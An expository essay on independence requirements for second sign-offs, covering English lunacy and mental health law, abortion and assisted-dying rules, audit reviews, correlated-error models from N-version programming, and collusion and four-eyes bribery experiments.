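# Independence requirements for a second sign-off on high-stakes decisions

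## What a second sign-off is and what the law asks of it

A second sign-off is a requirement that another person approve a decision before it takes effect. Legislators and organisations mostly reserve it for decisions that are hard to undo, such as detaining a psychiatric patient, ending a pregnancy, cremating a body or working on a nuclear weapon. Releasing a powerful AI model is also hard to undo, because its developer cannot recall the copies once outsiders have them.

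The first signer examines a case first and proposes a decision, which then needs the separate approval of a second approver. In a two-key sign-off, both must approve, so either can stop the decision. This can prevent a false approval, meaning approval of a case that the signers should have refused. It does not prevent a false refusal, where one of them turns down a case that deserved approval, and it probably makes false refusals more common because two people can now say no.

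Many other checks involve a second person without giving that person a veto. Advice is the closest to a second sign-off. A Dutch doctor who intends to perform euthanasia must consult an independent colleague, who sees the patient and writes an opinion, but the doctor can go ahead against that opinion and answer for it afterwards to a review committee. An appeal comes after the decision, usually because the person affected asks for it, while an audit comes afterwards whether or not anybody complains. England's *Lunacy Act 1890*, which governed confinement in asylums, provided for both an appeal and an audit in addition to the signatures it required. A private patient whom the judge had not seen before ordering the confinement could normally ask, within seven days of arriving, to see a different judge. Once a patient had been confined for a month, the asylum's doctor had to report on them to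 a national inspectorate, the Commissioners in Lunacy.

### Three faults and three kinds of independence

A second signature should catch honest error, deceit by the first signer, and collusion between the two signers, and each needs a different remedy. A careful colleague who rereads the file may well spot a mistake in the reasoning, but will probably miss a forged test result, because the forger wanted the file to look convincing. Seeing the patient in person is a better defence against forgery, but it doesn't help if the second signer is part of the scheme. To guard against collusion, the rule-maker needs a second signer who has no reason to take part.

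Hence the conditions that statutes attach to the second approver, which go under the single word "independent" and mean at least three things.

Independence of persons means that the second approver has no family, financial, business or employment ties that would give them a reason to agree. For example, two surgeons are independent in this sense if they have never worked together and neither earns anything from the operation they are approving.

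Independence of evidence means that the second approver has information that the first signer neither supplied nor controls. An accountant has such information if the balance comes from the bank, but not if it comes from a colleague's spreadsheet.

Independence of errors is a statistical condition: one signer's mistake on a case makes the other's no more likely. In symbols,

$$P(\text{second errs} \mid \text{first errs}) = P(\text{second errs}).$$

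Suppose a radiologist misses one tumour in ten. Her errors are independent of a colleague's if she also misses one in ten of the tumours he missed. She will usually miss more, because small, faint tumours are hard for everybody to see. The faintness is a common cause, meaning a single fact, tool, source or belief that leads both signers to make the same error.

A rule can secure one of these without the others. Two strangers who read the same misleading file have only independence of persons. A married couple who each run their own tests on a patient have independence of evidence, but they also have an obvious reason to back each other up. Two unrelated doctors can each see the patient alone and still make the same mistake because the patient's brother told them both the same lie. A legislature can forbid business partners to sign together and can order a second visit to the patient, but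 it cannot order errors to be independent. Someone has to measure whether two people's mistakes are related.

### The English lunacy certificates

The oldest detailed model is the English law on confining people as insane, which came to require two signatures in stages. Eighteenth-century private madhouses often took patients at the insistence of relatives, who paid the bills, so proprietors had little reason to release anyone. The first remedy, quoted in Sheppard's *History*, a chronology of English mental health law, was an Act of 1774 that fined a proprietor £100 for taking a patient without a written order from one physician, surgeon or apothecary. In 1828 Parliament raised the requirement to two signatures. *Madhouses before A.D. 1846* (1918), an article in the weekly *The Hospital*, credits the 1828 law with ending the practice of confining people with no formality beyond payment. The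 article overlooks the 1774 Act, although Sheppard considers that Act a token gesture because it left out paupers.

Under the Act of 1845, according to a contemporary journal column, *Medical Intelligence and News*, the two doctors could not be partners, relatives of the patient, or personally interested in the confinement. A relative or other responsible party also had to sign an order. The column made this point to correct a society that had claimed two physicians could commit someone on their own authority, but it conceded the likely retort that anybody will sign an order. Each doctor also had to examine the patient in person and "apart from any other practitioner", according to *Medical Certificates in Lunacy*, another Victorian article. Some reformers wanted three or even four certificates.

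*The New Lunacy Act* explained to asylum proprietors at the time that the certificate, as revised in 1853, had separate headings for facts the doctor had observed and facts other people had reported. Private patients got two such certificates and paupers got one. A parliamentary committee later proposed two for everyone. In remarks reprinted in *The lunacy laws*, the Commissioners in Lunacy replied that a second certificate would cost ratepayers money and that they did not think it necessary as a protection.

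The 1890 Act drew all this together. To confine a private patient, a petitioner (if possible the spouse or a relative) went to a judge or specially appointed magistrate with two medical certificates on separate sheets of paper. The main conditions on the certificates were these:

- Each doctor had to have examined the patient no more than seven clear days before the petition, and "separately from the other". The certificate form in the Act's schedule had the doctor attest to this.
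- Each certificate had to keep observed facts apart from reported ones, and no judge could make an order on a certificate that rested on reported facts alone.
- The petitioner could not sign a certificate. Nor could the petitioner's close relatives, in-laws, business partner or assistant.
- The asylum's manager and its regular doctor could not sign either, nor could anyone with an interest in the payments for the patient, nor the families and partners of all these people.
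- The two doctors could not be close relatives, partners or assistants of each other. (The list for this last case omits husband and wife, who appear in the other lists, perhaps because so few women practised medicine.)

The Act did much to secure independence of persons and less to secure independence of evidence. It did not require blind examination, in which the second approver does not know the first signer's conclusion. Under these conditions, the second doctor could read the first certificate or discuss the case beforehand. There was also a tension between independence and knowledge of the patient, since one certificate had to come, where practicable, from the patient's usual doctor, who knew the patient best and probably knew the family too.

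*Defects in the Lunacy Law* (1918), an article in *The Hospital*, calls the separate examination "an empty form" because each doctor made sure to spend a short time alone with the patient, but neither ever based his certificate wholly on what he saw then. It argues that two doctors who meant to conspire would hardly do so in front of the patient, and says that in seventy-three years nobody had even alleged that certifying doctors had colluded to confine someone wrongly. In its view, a joint examination would protect patients better.

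The article is right that separate visits do not stop doctors who have already agreed what to write, and the same limit applies to any rule of this kind. But separate visits also guard against influence without collusion, which the article overlooks. A doctor who watches a colleague question a patient picks up the colleague's view of the case, even if both are honest. Separate visits guard against this only if the doctors take them seriously, and in the article's account they did not. The record was also less clean than the article suggests. In *Ruck v. Stilwell*, tried in 1859, a man who had spent ten months in an asylum testified that the second certifying doctor talked to him for about ten minutes with the first one present throughout. His barrister told the jury that the second doctor took 15 per cent of the asylum's receipts. However, the parliamentary committee of 1877–78 heard evidence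 for 27 days and, as *The lunacy laws* reports, found that the allegations of bad faith or serious abuse "were not substantiated". Successful collusion leaves little for a committee to find, so the absence of proven cases is weak evidence in either direction.

Parliament dropped the requirement to examine separately in 1959.

### Rules in force in October 2026

The *Mental Health Act 1983* still requires two medical recommendations, from doctors who have personally examined the patient "either together or separately". If they go separately, no more than five days may pass between the visits. With these recommendations, a hospital can hold someone for assessment for up to 28 days under Part II of the Act. Regulations on conflicts of interest rule out certain relatives and associates. The applicant, usually an approved mental health professional (often a social worker), must also interview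 the patient, and must normally consult the nearest relative before a longer detention for treatment. The applicant is therefore a third check, separate from the two doctors. Parliament passed a reforming Act in 2025, but according to tri.x's *Understanding the Mental Health Act 1983*, guidance for social care staff with a note added in May 2026, most of the reforms were not yet in force, and the government was expected to phase them in over eight to ten years.

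The Abortion Act 1967, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, requires much less. Two doctors must form the opinion, in good faith, that the case meets one of the legal grounds. Neither has to meet the woman, and the official certificate lets a doctor record not having seen her. This helps to explain how inspectors in 2012 found forms that doctors had signed in advance.

Canada and Oregon both require two practitioners to approve an assisted death, but they set different requirements for the second opinion. Section 241.2 of Canada's Criminal Code requires the two practitioners to be independent. Neither may supervise or mentor the other, knowingly stand to gain from the death beyond a normal fee, or have any other connection to the colleague or patient that they believe would affect their objectivity. The second practitioner must confirm in writing that the patient qualifies, but the section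 does not expressly require them to examine the patient. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act requires the consulting physician to examine the patient and the medical records before confirming the diagnosis. It has no rule about ties between the two physicians, although it restricts who may witness the patient's written request.

The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task that gives access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. This differs from a sign-off in which one person examines a case and passes it on, because the two people watch each other work. A screening programme vets each person's reliability, but not the relationship between them.

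The newest rule, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by face or another bodily feature, typically at a distance and without that person's active involvement. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, allow both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They also suggest that an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. Both people start from the match the software proposed, so a poor image or a misleading resemblance can lead both to make the same mistake. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users, are exempt wherever EU or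 national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

Article 14(5) does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and delayed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

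In the table, "separate examination" means that the second approver personally inspects the case rather than reading the first signer's account. "Independent questioning" means that the second approver must question people other than the first signer who know the facts.

| Rule | Excludes ties? | Requires separate examination? | Requires independent questioning? | In force, October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
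| Detention, Mental Health Act 1983 | Yes, by regulations | Yes, but the two doctors may examine together | Not by the second doctor | Yes |
| Abortion Act 1967 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assisted dying, Canada | Yes | Not expressly; a written opinion | No | Yes |
| Assisted dying, Oregon | Not between the two physicians | Yes, of patient and records | No | Yes |
| Two-person rule, US nuclear weapons | No; vets each person individually | No; both watch the same task | No | Yes |
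| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | No | Yes, each person verifies the match | No | No; from 2 December 2027 |

Some of these rules require only one sign-off in an emergency. Under the Abortion Act, one doctor is enough when an abortion is immediately necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. A psychiatric patient can be held for up to 72 hours on one recommendation. The 1890 Act also allowed an urgency order on a single certificate, and the order normally lasted seven days.

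No entry in the questioning column is a plain yes. The second medical certificate that England and Wales used to require before a cremation was unusual in including a duty to question someone other than the first signer. Elsewhere, a second approver can comply fully while hearing about the case only from the first signer and, where the rule requires an examination, from the patient. That may not be enough to discover that the first signer is lying or has believed someone who is.

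## How far a second approver lowers the risk of error

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), compared two ways for a pair of people to screen investment projects: a "hierarchy", where a project goes ahead only if both approve, and a "polyarchy", where one approval is enough. The hierarchy, which corresponds to a two-key sign-off, accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but also fewer good ones.

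If each signer wrongly approves 10% of bad cases and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1% of bad cases (0.1 × 0.1). But because a good case also needs both approvals, the pair will refuse 9.75% of good cases (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

Whether a second approver is worth adding depends on how common bad cases are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 proposals in 10,000 are bad, the second approver prevents 9 false approvals and adds about 470 false refusals, which is worthwhile only if a false approval does at least 52 times as much harm as a false refusal. This is easy to believe for cremation, since a false refusal usually means a delay and a false approval can destroy the evidence of a murder. It is harder to believe for the detention of a suicidal patient, who may die after a false refusal. A third approver would prevent about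 one more false approval and add nearly 450 false refusals, so a false approval would have to do about 500 times as much harm as a false refusal to justify adding one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the same trade-off against the cost of each extra evaluation to find the best number of approvers.

### Why two strangers make the same mistake

These figures depend on the approvers making independent errors. Engineers hoped for the same independence in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independent errors are too much to expect even from people who have never met, and its argument applies equally well to approvers.

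Let θ(x) be the chance that a competent approver, picked at random, wrongly passes a particular bad case x. If an organisation picks two approvers separately and they do not confer, both pass that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the bad cases that come up gives

$$P(\text{both pass}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where E stands for the average over bad cases and Var for the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one case to another. The first term is the answer under independence. A variance is never negative, so in this model assuming independence can only make the pair look better than it is.

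In every row of this table, a single approver misses 10% of bad cases on average.

| One approver's miss rate | Both miss | Second misses, if the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every case | 1% | 10% |
| 5% on half of cases, 15% on the other half | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 91% on a tenth of cases, 1% on the rest | 8.3% | 83% |
| 100% on a tenth of cases, 0% on the rest | 10% | 100% |

Mild differences in difficulty between cases barely reduce the benefit of a second approver, but a small group of cases that nearly everybody misses reduces it a lot. With the miss rates in the third row, 91% of the first approver's misses are hard cases, and the second approver misses nine in ten of those too. The second approver catches almost all of the other 9%, which are easy cases.

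The signers in the model don't copy each other, but the first signer's mistake is still a sign that the case is hard, as with the radiologists and their faint tumours. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the chance that the second signer fails, given that the first did, as E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The last column of the table uses this formula.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that errors are independent only if every case is equally hard, apart from cases that never come up. They thought this unlikely in most applications, and a low error rate does not make cases equally hard. They compared one program with a majority vote of five, using a hypothetical spread of difficulty and programs that fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000. The vote cut failures about 100-fold, whereas it would have cut them more than 100,000-fold if errors were independent.

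More signatures are a poor remedy. If a tenth of bad cases get past each approver 91% of the time, they still have a 39% chance of getting past ten approvers in a row, so the ten would let through 3.9% of all bad cases. If each of the ten also refused 5% of good cases independently, together they would refuse 40% of them. (Shared errors do soften false refusals. Two signers who balk at the same good cases refuse fewer than 9.75% between them, and two who agree about everything refuse only 5%. At that point the second signature costs some time and changes nothing else.)

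### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, separately write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results on a case differed from those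 of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 if errors were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the gap of about 100 standard deviations far exceeds what that level requires.

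In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. No rule about family or business ties could have prevented the programmers from forgetting the same piece of geometry.

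About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests catch the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If the same is true of approvers, training and supervision would first remove the mistakes peculiar to each person, and a growing share of the remaining errors would be ones everybody makes. Littlewood raises the same possibility for engineering systems but says there is little hard evidence either way.

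Researchers who had promoted N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the experiment's programmers were students on a class project, the program was small, and the testing and working methods were lax. They cited a UCLA study with stricter methods, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested for independence in the UCLA study. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's 64-page specification had dictated much of the design, leaving little room for the programs to differ.

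The critics' objection about students and small programs was reasonable, although one participant with over ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none. A better answer to the objection is the replication by a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The team collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

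Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a majority vote of three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on about 40 cases in a million, against 700 for a single program. Independent errors would have brought that down to about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average promises little about any particular group. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a backup program covered for about 70% of the main program's failures. (Interest in the technique has revived now that language models write code cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, though programs from similar models may well share faults too.)

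An organisation would find it harder to measure how often its own approvers fail together. To estimate how difficulty varies between cases, it would have to give the same cases to many approvers and know for certain which were bad. Testing the pair as a whole is simpler but slow. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure. Few organisations have ever identified that many bad cases. For life-critical software, which must be far more reliable, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at all.

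### Approvers who work differently

If people with similar training stumble on the same cases, it may help to choose a second approver who works in another way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to methods that each have their own pattern of difficulty. With methods A and B,

$$P(\text{both pass}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

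The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. If cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independent signers would. Two approvers drawn at random from the same pool cannot do better than independent signers, because the covariance is replaced by a variance, which can't be negative.

Suppose that half of all bad cases contain a forged document and half contain a lie told by a witness. One approver analyses documents and misses 1% of the forgeries and 19% of the lies. The other interviews witnesses and misses 19% of the forgeries and 1% of the lies. Each misses 10% of bad cases overall, but both miss the same case 0.19% of the time. Two approvers with the same 10% error rate would both miss 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and two document analysts would both miss 1.81%.

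Choosing a less accurate second approver can leave fewer errors undetected. Suppose the first signer misses 91% of a hard tenth of bad cases and 1% of the rest, which is 10% overall. If the second approver has the same strengths and weaknesses, both will miss 8.3% of bad cases. If the second approver misses 30% of all bad cases but does no worse on the hard ones, both will miss 3%.

In practice, it is hard to know which differences matter. Littlewood and Miller's better-than-independent result is a theoretical possibility, and an organisation can easily vary something irrelevant. For example, using a different programming language would not have helped the students who forgot about 180 degrees.

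Keeping people apart can also make some errors more likely. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using diverse software on its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The writer in *The Hospital* who wanted two doctors to examine asylum patients together may have had a similar concern.

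### When the first signer lies

These formulas all assume that the first signer is trying to get the answer right. A signer who wants a bad case to go through will approve it every time, so the chance of a false approval is the second approver's chance of missing it. If honest signers each miss 10% of bad cases, independently of each other, a bad case gets through 10% of the time when the first signer is dishonest, compared with 1% when both are honest.

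Even 10% is probably optimistic, because a liar can choose which case to submit and prepare the file, while honest signers make mistakes on whatever cases come up. If approvers miss some kinds of bad case 91% of the time, someone who knows which kinds has a 91% chance of getting one approved, however well approvers do on average.

A few dishonest first signers can therefore account for most false approvals. Suppose that one bad case in 20 comes from a dishonest first signer, and that the second approver misses half of those. If both signers in the remaining cases are honest and each independently misses 10% of bad cases, then 0.95% of all bad cases are approved through honest mistakes and 2.5% through deceit, so deceit causes nearly three quarters of the false approvals.

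It seems reasonable to assign probabilities to deliberate deception in sign-offs, because the approver doesn't know what is in the file, even though the liar does. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, met objections to putting probabilities on deliberate acts among computer security researchers. They compare these objections to an older claim that software failures were too systematic for probability, and think both mistake the nature of the uncertainty. An approver can reasonably estimate how often a given kind of check would expose a forgery, but not from honest cases, because nobody prepared those cases to deceive.

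### How much carelessness cancels the gain

The calculations above also assume that each signer is as careful as a signer working alone. People may be less careful when they know that a colleague will check their work, and a later section covers measurements of this effect. We can use the formula to calculate how much less careful the signers can be before a two-key sign-off is no safer than one signer working alone.

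If two signers' errors are independent and each misses a fraction m of bad cases, the pair misses m². A careful signer working alone misses 10%, so a second signature stops helping if each signer's miss rate rises to about 32%, where m² = 0.10. That is about three times the original rate, which leaves a fair margin. The margin is wider for better signers. If each would miss only 1% alone, their miss rates could rise to 10% before the second signature stopped helping.

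The margin nearly disappears when a few cases are very hard. If each signer misses 91% of the hardest tenth of cases and 1% of the rest, the pair misses 8.3% of all cases even at full effort. Both rates need to rise by only about a tenth, to almost 100% and 1.1%, for the pair to miss 10%. Each signer's average miss rate then rises from 10% to 11%, a change probably too small for a supervisor to notice.

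If only one signer becomes less careful, the pair does no worse than the careful signer would alone. For example, if the first signer approves everything, the second does all the checking.

A second signature that no longer reduces honest mistakes could still be worth keeping as a check on fraud. A dishonest signer working alone always succeeds, so even a careless second approver who misses 32% of lies stops the other 68%. This requires the approver to have some way of finding out that the first signer is lying.

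## Excluding relatives, partners and people with a stake

An approver who discovers that the first signer is lying must also be willing to refuse. The first signer's spouse, business partner or employee may not be willing, so legislators have long forbidden such people to sign. For psychiatric detention in England, *The Mental Health (Conflicts of Interest) (England) Regulations 2008* list the ties that are currently forbidden. The health secretary made these regulations under section 12A of the *Mental Health Act 1983*.

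The list covers everyone who formally assesses the patient, normally two doctors and an approved mental health professional. It includes their ties to one another as well as to the patient. If the patient's nearest relative makes the application instead of the professional, most of the list also covers that relative. A potential conflict is enough to rule an assessor out, without proof that a tie affected anyone's judgement.

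### Four tests for the people who detain a patient

The financial test excludes any assessor with a financial interest in the outcome of the decision. It would have excluded the certifying doctor in *Ruck v. Stilwell*, if he did take 15 per cent of the asylum's receipts. It also stops two doctors on a private hospital's staff from jointly sending a patient there, though one of them can sign with a doctor from elsewhere. This limit doesn't apply to NHS hospitals, perhaps because their doctors have less to gain from admitting a patient.

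The business test rules out an assessor who is closely involved in the same venture as the patient or another assessor, for example as a partner, director or major shareholder. Two general practitioners who own a practice together cannot both sign. Either would stand to lose money by exposing the other. The test also prevents a company director who is a doctor from helping to detain a fellow director during a boardroom dispute.

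Under the professional test, an assessor may not employ or direct the work of another assessor or the patient, so a consultant cannot sign with her own trainee. The three assessors also may not all belong to one clinical team, and none may assess a teammate. Two of the three can still be close colleagues, so the rule guarantees only one assessor from outside the team.

The personal test covers parents, children, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews, first cousins and most in-laws, along with step-relations and anyone living with the other person as a spouse. It also covers husbands and wives, including two doctors who are married to each other, a case that the 1890 Act omitted. Former spouses are covered too, though they may have the opposite motive from other relatives, since a doctor might want an ex-husband detained.

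*The Mental Health (Conflicts of Interest) (Wales) Regulations 2008* are stricter about hospitals. Neither doctor may be on the staff of the hospital that would admit the patient if it is private, and only one may be if it is public. If one assessor works under another, the Welsh rule disqualifies the subordinate, while the English rule disqualifies the boss. Both rules prevent the two from signing together, but the Welsh rule seems better because a boss who has stepped aside can still let a subordinate know what result he expects.

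The Welsh rule for emergencies is much looser than the English one. If delay would put someone at serious risk, Wales waives all four tests, so a doctor and her husband could technically certify the same patient. England waives only the same-team part of the professional test. Wales's wider exception is hard to justify because the Act already lets a hospital hold someone for up to 72 hours on a single recommendation, which in most places should be long enough to find an unrelated doctor.

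### Two partners in one audit firm

The American rule for approving audit reports would fail the English business test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, requires a second person to approve each audit report before the client can use it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this reviewer examines the audit team's significant judgements, such as where fraud is most likely and how large an error must be to matter, by talking to the team and reading its documents. The reviewer may approve the report only if a review done with proper care has found no significant deficiency.

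The reviewer must be independent of the audited company but need not be independent of the colleague who led the audit. A reviewer from inside the firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent post, so both will often share in the profits from that client. The firm may bring in an outsider but does not have to.

A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that partners share losses as well as profits, so one who lets a bad audit through may have to help pay for the lawsuit. The defence is weaker if the damage will surface only after the partner has retired, or if the firm depends heavily on one client.

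*AS 1220* also has a cooling-off period. Anyone who led either of the two preceding audits of a company cannot review the current one, so a partner who led the 2023 audit cannot be the reviewer until the 2026 audit. Without this rule, a partner could hand the audit to a successor, become the reviewer, and approve figures that rest on his own earlier judgements. Some small audit firms are exempt. The amended standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, keeps the cooling-off period. The English regulations have no similar rule for working relationships, so a consultant who supervised a trainee until last month can sign with her today.

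The PCAOB's staff examined the standard's effects in *Engagement Quality Review*. They found that reviewers became involved earlier and that audits improved somewhat, at the cost of very little extra time, but they do not claim that the standard caused the improvement. Many reviews are still poor. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that inspectors criticised 42 per cent of the firms they inspected in 2022 for quality-control problems connected with these reviews. The failings in the staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) include appointing a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge and holding no review at all. A rule about ties does nothing about either. (Inspectors have since found far fewer deficiencies in the Big Four's audits generally, though CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be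 True?* (2026) doubts that the improvement is real.)

### When two signers gain by agreeing

Suppose a client will gain 100 if two signers approve a case that both know to be bad. He offers each of them 30 and keeps 40. Requiring a second signature doubles what he spends on bribes, but all three still gain at the expense of whoever the sign-off was supposed to protect.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) credits the economist Jean Tirole with the first study of such bribes, in 1986. His model had a boss, a worker who knows more than the boss, and one supervisor whom the worker can bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée added a second supervisor and set the two against each other. If one approves a bad case and the other reports it with proof, the liar pays a penalty and the truth-teller collects a reward.

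Suppose the penalty and the reward are both 60, and the client offers each signer 50, which is everything the client stands to gain. Whether a signer gets the bribe depends only on what that signer does. Each cell lists signer A's payoff first.

| | B refuses | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| **A approves** | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Signer A does better by refusing whatever B does, getting 0 rather than −10 if B refuses and 60 rather than 50 if B approves. The same holds for B, so both refuse, although each would have been 50 better off if both had approved. To get both to approve, the client would have to offer each at least 60, and he does not have 120 to spend.

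Now suppose that A and B are married and share their money. If one exposes the other, the household collects a reward of 60 and a bribe of 50 but pays a penalty of 60, leaving 50. If both approve, it collects 100. The reward that made strangers betray each other doesn't work here, because the other spouse's penalty cancels it. This seems to be the best argument for excluding spouses and business partners.

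Even strangers can defeat the scheme if they can talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion is more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. The order of signing matters too. In the table, the signers decide at the same time, but in most sign-offs one goes first and both know who it was. Once the first signer has approved, the client can offer the second signer 61, which is more than the reward. The first signer can foresee this and will accept a small bribe, because there is little danger of exposure. The client gets his approval for a little over 61 and keeps most of the rest.

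Raising the reward above 100 would not solve the problem, because the client and a signer could then stage a bribe, report it and split the money. Kofman and Lawarrée instead propose keeping the first supervisor from knowing whether he is first or second, while sometimes telling the second that he is second. A supervisor who knows that someone else has already lied can be sure of the reward for reporting, so he will want a larger bribe than a client who doesn't know this will offer. This may work for tax inspectors, but it is hard to imagine for two doctors with one patient.

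A simpler remedy is to add an outsider whom the client cannot bribe. Suppose this outsider re-examines one case in four, and each signer caught approving a bad case loses 200. The two signers will each want at least 50 to take that risk, so the client would have to pay 100 for a three-in-four chance of gaining 100. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), an earlier paper by Kofman and Lawarrée, models internal auditors who cost nothing but may collude and external auditors who are expensive but never collude. The best contract in that model may involve using the external auditor at random, which saves much of the expense.

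In the 1993 model, punishing the client can backfire because it raises the bribe he is willing to pay. If exposure costs him a fine of 50 on top of his lost gain of 100, he will pay up to 150 to avoid it. He can then offer two signers 70 each, which is more than the reward of 60 in the table. Penalizing the signers avoids this problem, but it may not be enough either. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that if an auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, even very stiff sanctions on fraud cannot make the auditor worth having.

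All of this assumes that the conspirators can find each other. Angelovski and colleagues (2024) describe a bank cashier who wants to swindle an employer that requires two employees to approve each transaction. The cashier needs an accomplice, and asking the wrong colleague could end the plan. Asking a spouse is much safer, so excluding spouses as approvers makes an accomplice harder to find, even if many corruptible colleagues remain.

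### The four-eyes principle in the laboratory

Banks and anti-corruption agencies call a two-key sign-off the "four-eyes principle" and recommend it widely. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff (2015) lists it among six anti-corruption practices that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. Lambsdorff bases this partly on an experiment at the University of Munich, which Schikora (2011) reports in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*.

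Schikora's 192 participants played ten rounds of a bribery game with the same anonymous partners, under instructions that did not mention bribes. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which tripled on the way. An official who accepted the money could do the briber a favour or just keep the payment. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost the official 4 and the public 24. Depending on the session, the "public" was either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

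In some sessions, two officials decided together. Each chose privately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. After that, either could veto the deal.

With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. If two officials, each with a veto, had voted as lone officials did, the rate should have been between 6 per cent, if their votes were independent, and 25 per cent, if they always agreed. Instead it rose to 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe and to 42 per cent when they split it. Bribers also offered more when the officials had to split the money.

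Much of the increase came from officials who changed their minds. When two officials disagreed at first, the deal still went through in 73 per cent of cases if each received the full bribe and in 53 per cent if they split it. The reluctant official could have stopped it by doing nothing. Only about one message in eight mentioned the harm to others, and the reply was usually an argument for continuing to take the money.

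If the officials' first votes had been final, the corruption rate would have been about 24 per cent with full bribes and 22 per cent with split ones. So discussion roughly doubled corruption, but even without discussion, a veto would barely have reduced it. This is a rough inference, because earlier conversations would have influenced later votes.

Professionals might well behave differently, because average earnings were about €14, nobody could lose a licence or go to prison, and an honest official had no one to report a partner to. But professionals who have worked together for years may find it easier to trust each other with a secret than anonymous strangers in a laboratory do. The experiment included only 28 pairs of officials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

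The experiment is also an odd test of a second approver, because both officials stood to gain from the bribe. It shows what happens without independence of persons. Even so, most of the English list would not have excluded these pairs, because they had no family, business or professional tie. Only the test for a financial interest in the outcome would have excluded them, and officials would not declare a real bribe.

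Later experiments have had mixed results. One applied the four-eyes principle to the briber, so that two people had to decide whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition mainly helps conspirators trust each other. In a student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noted that officials could communicate in two experiments where four eyes increased corruption, but not in one where it reduced corruption. She tested whether communication explained the difference and found no significant effect, though a student experiment is weak evidence.

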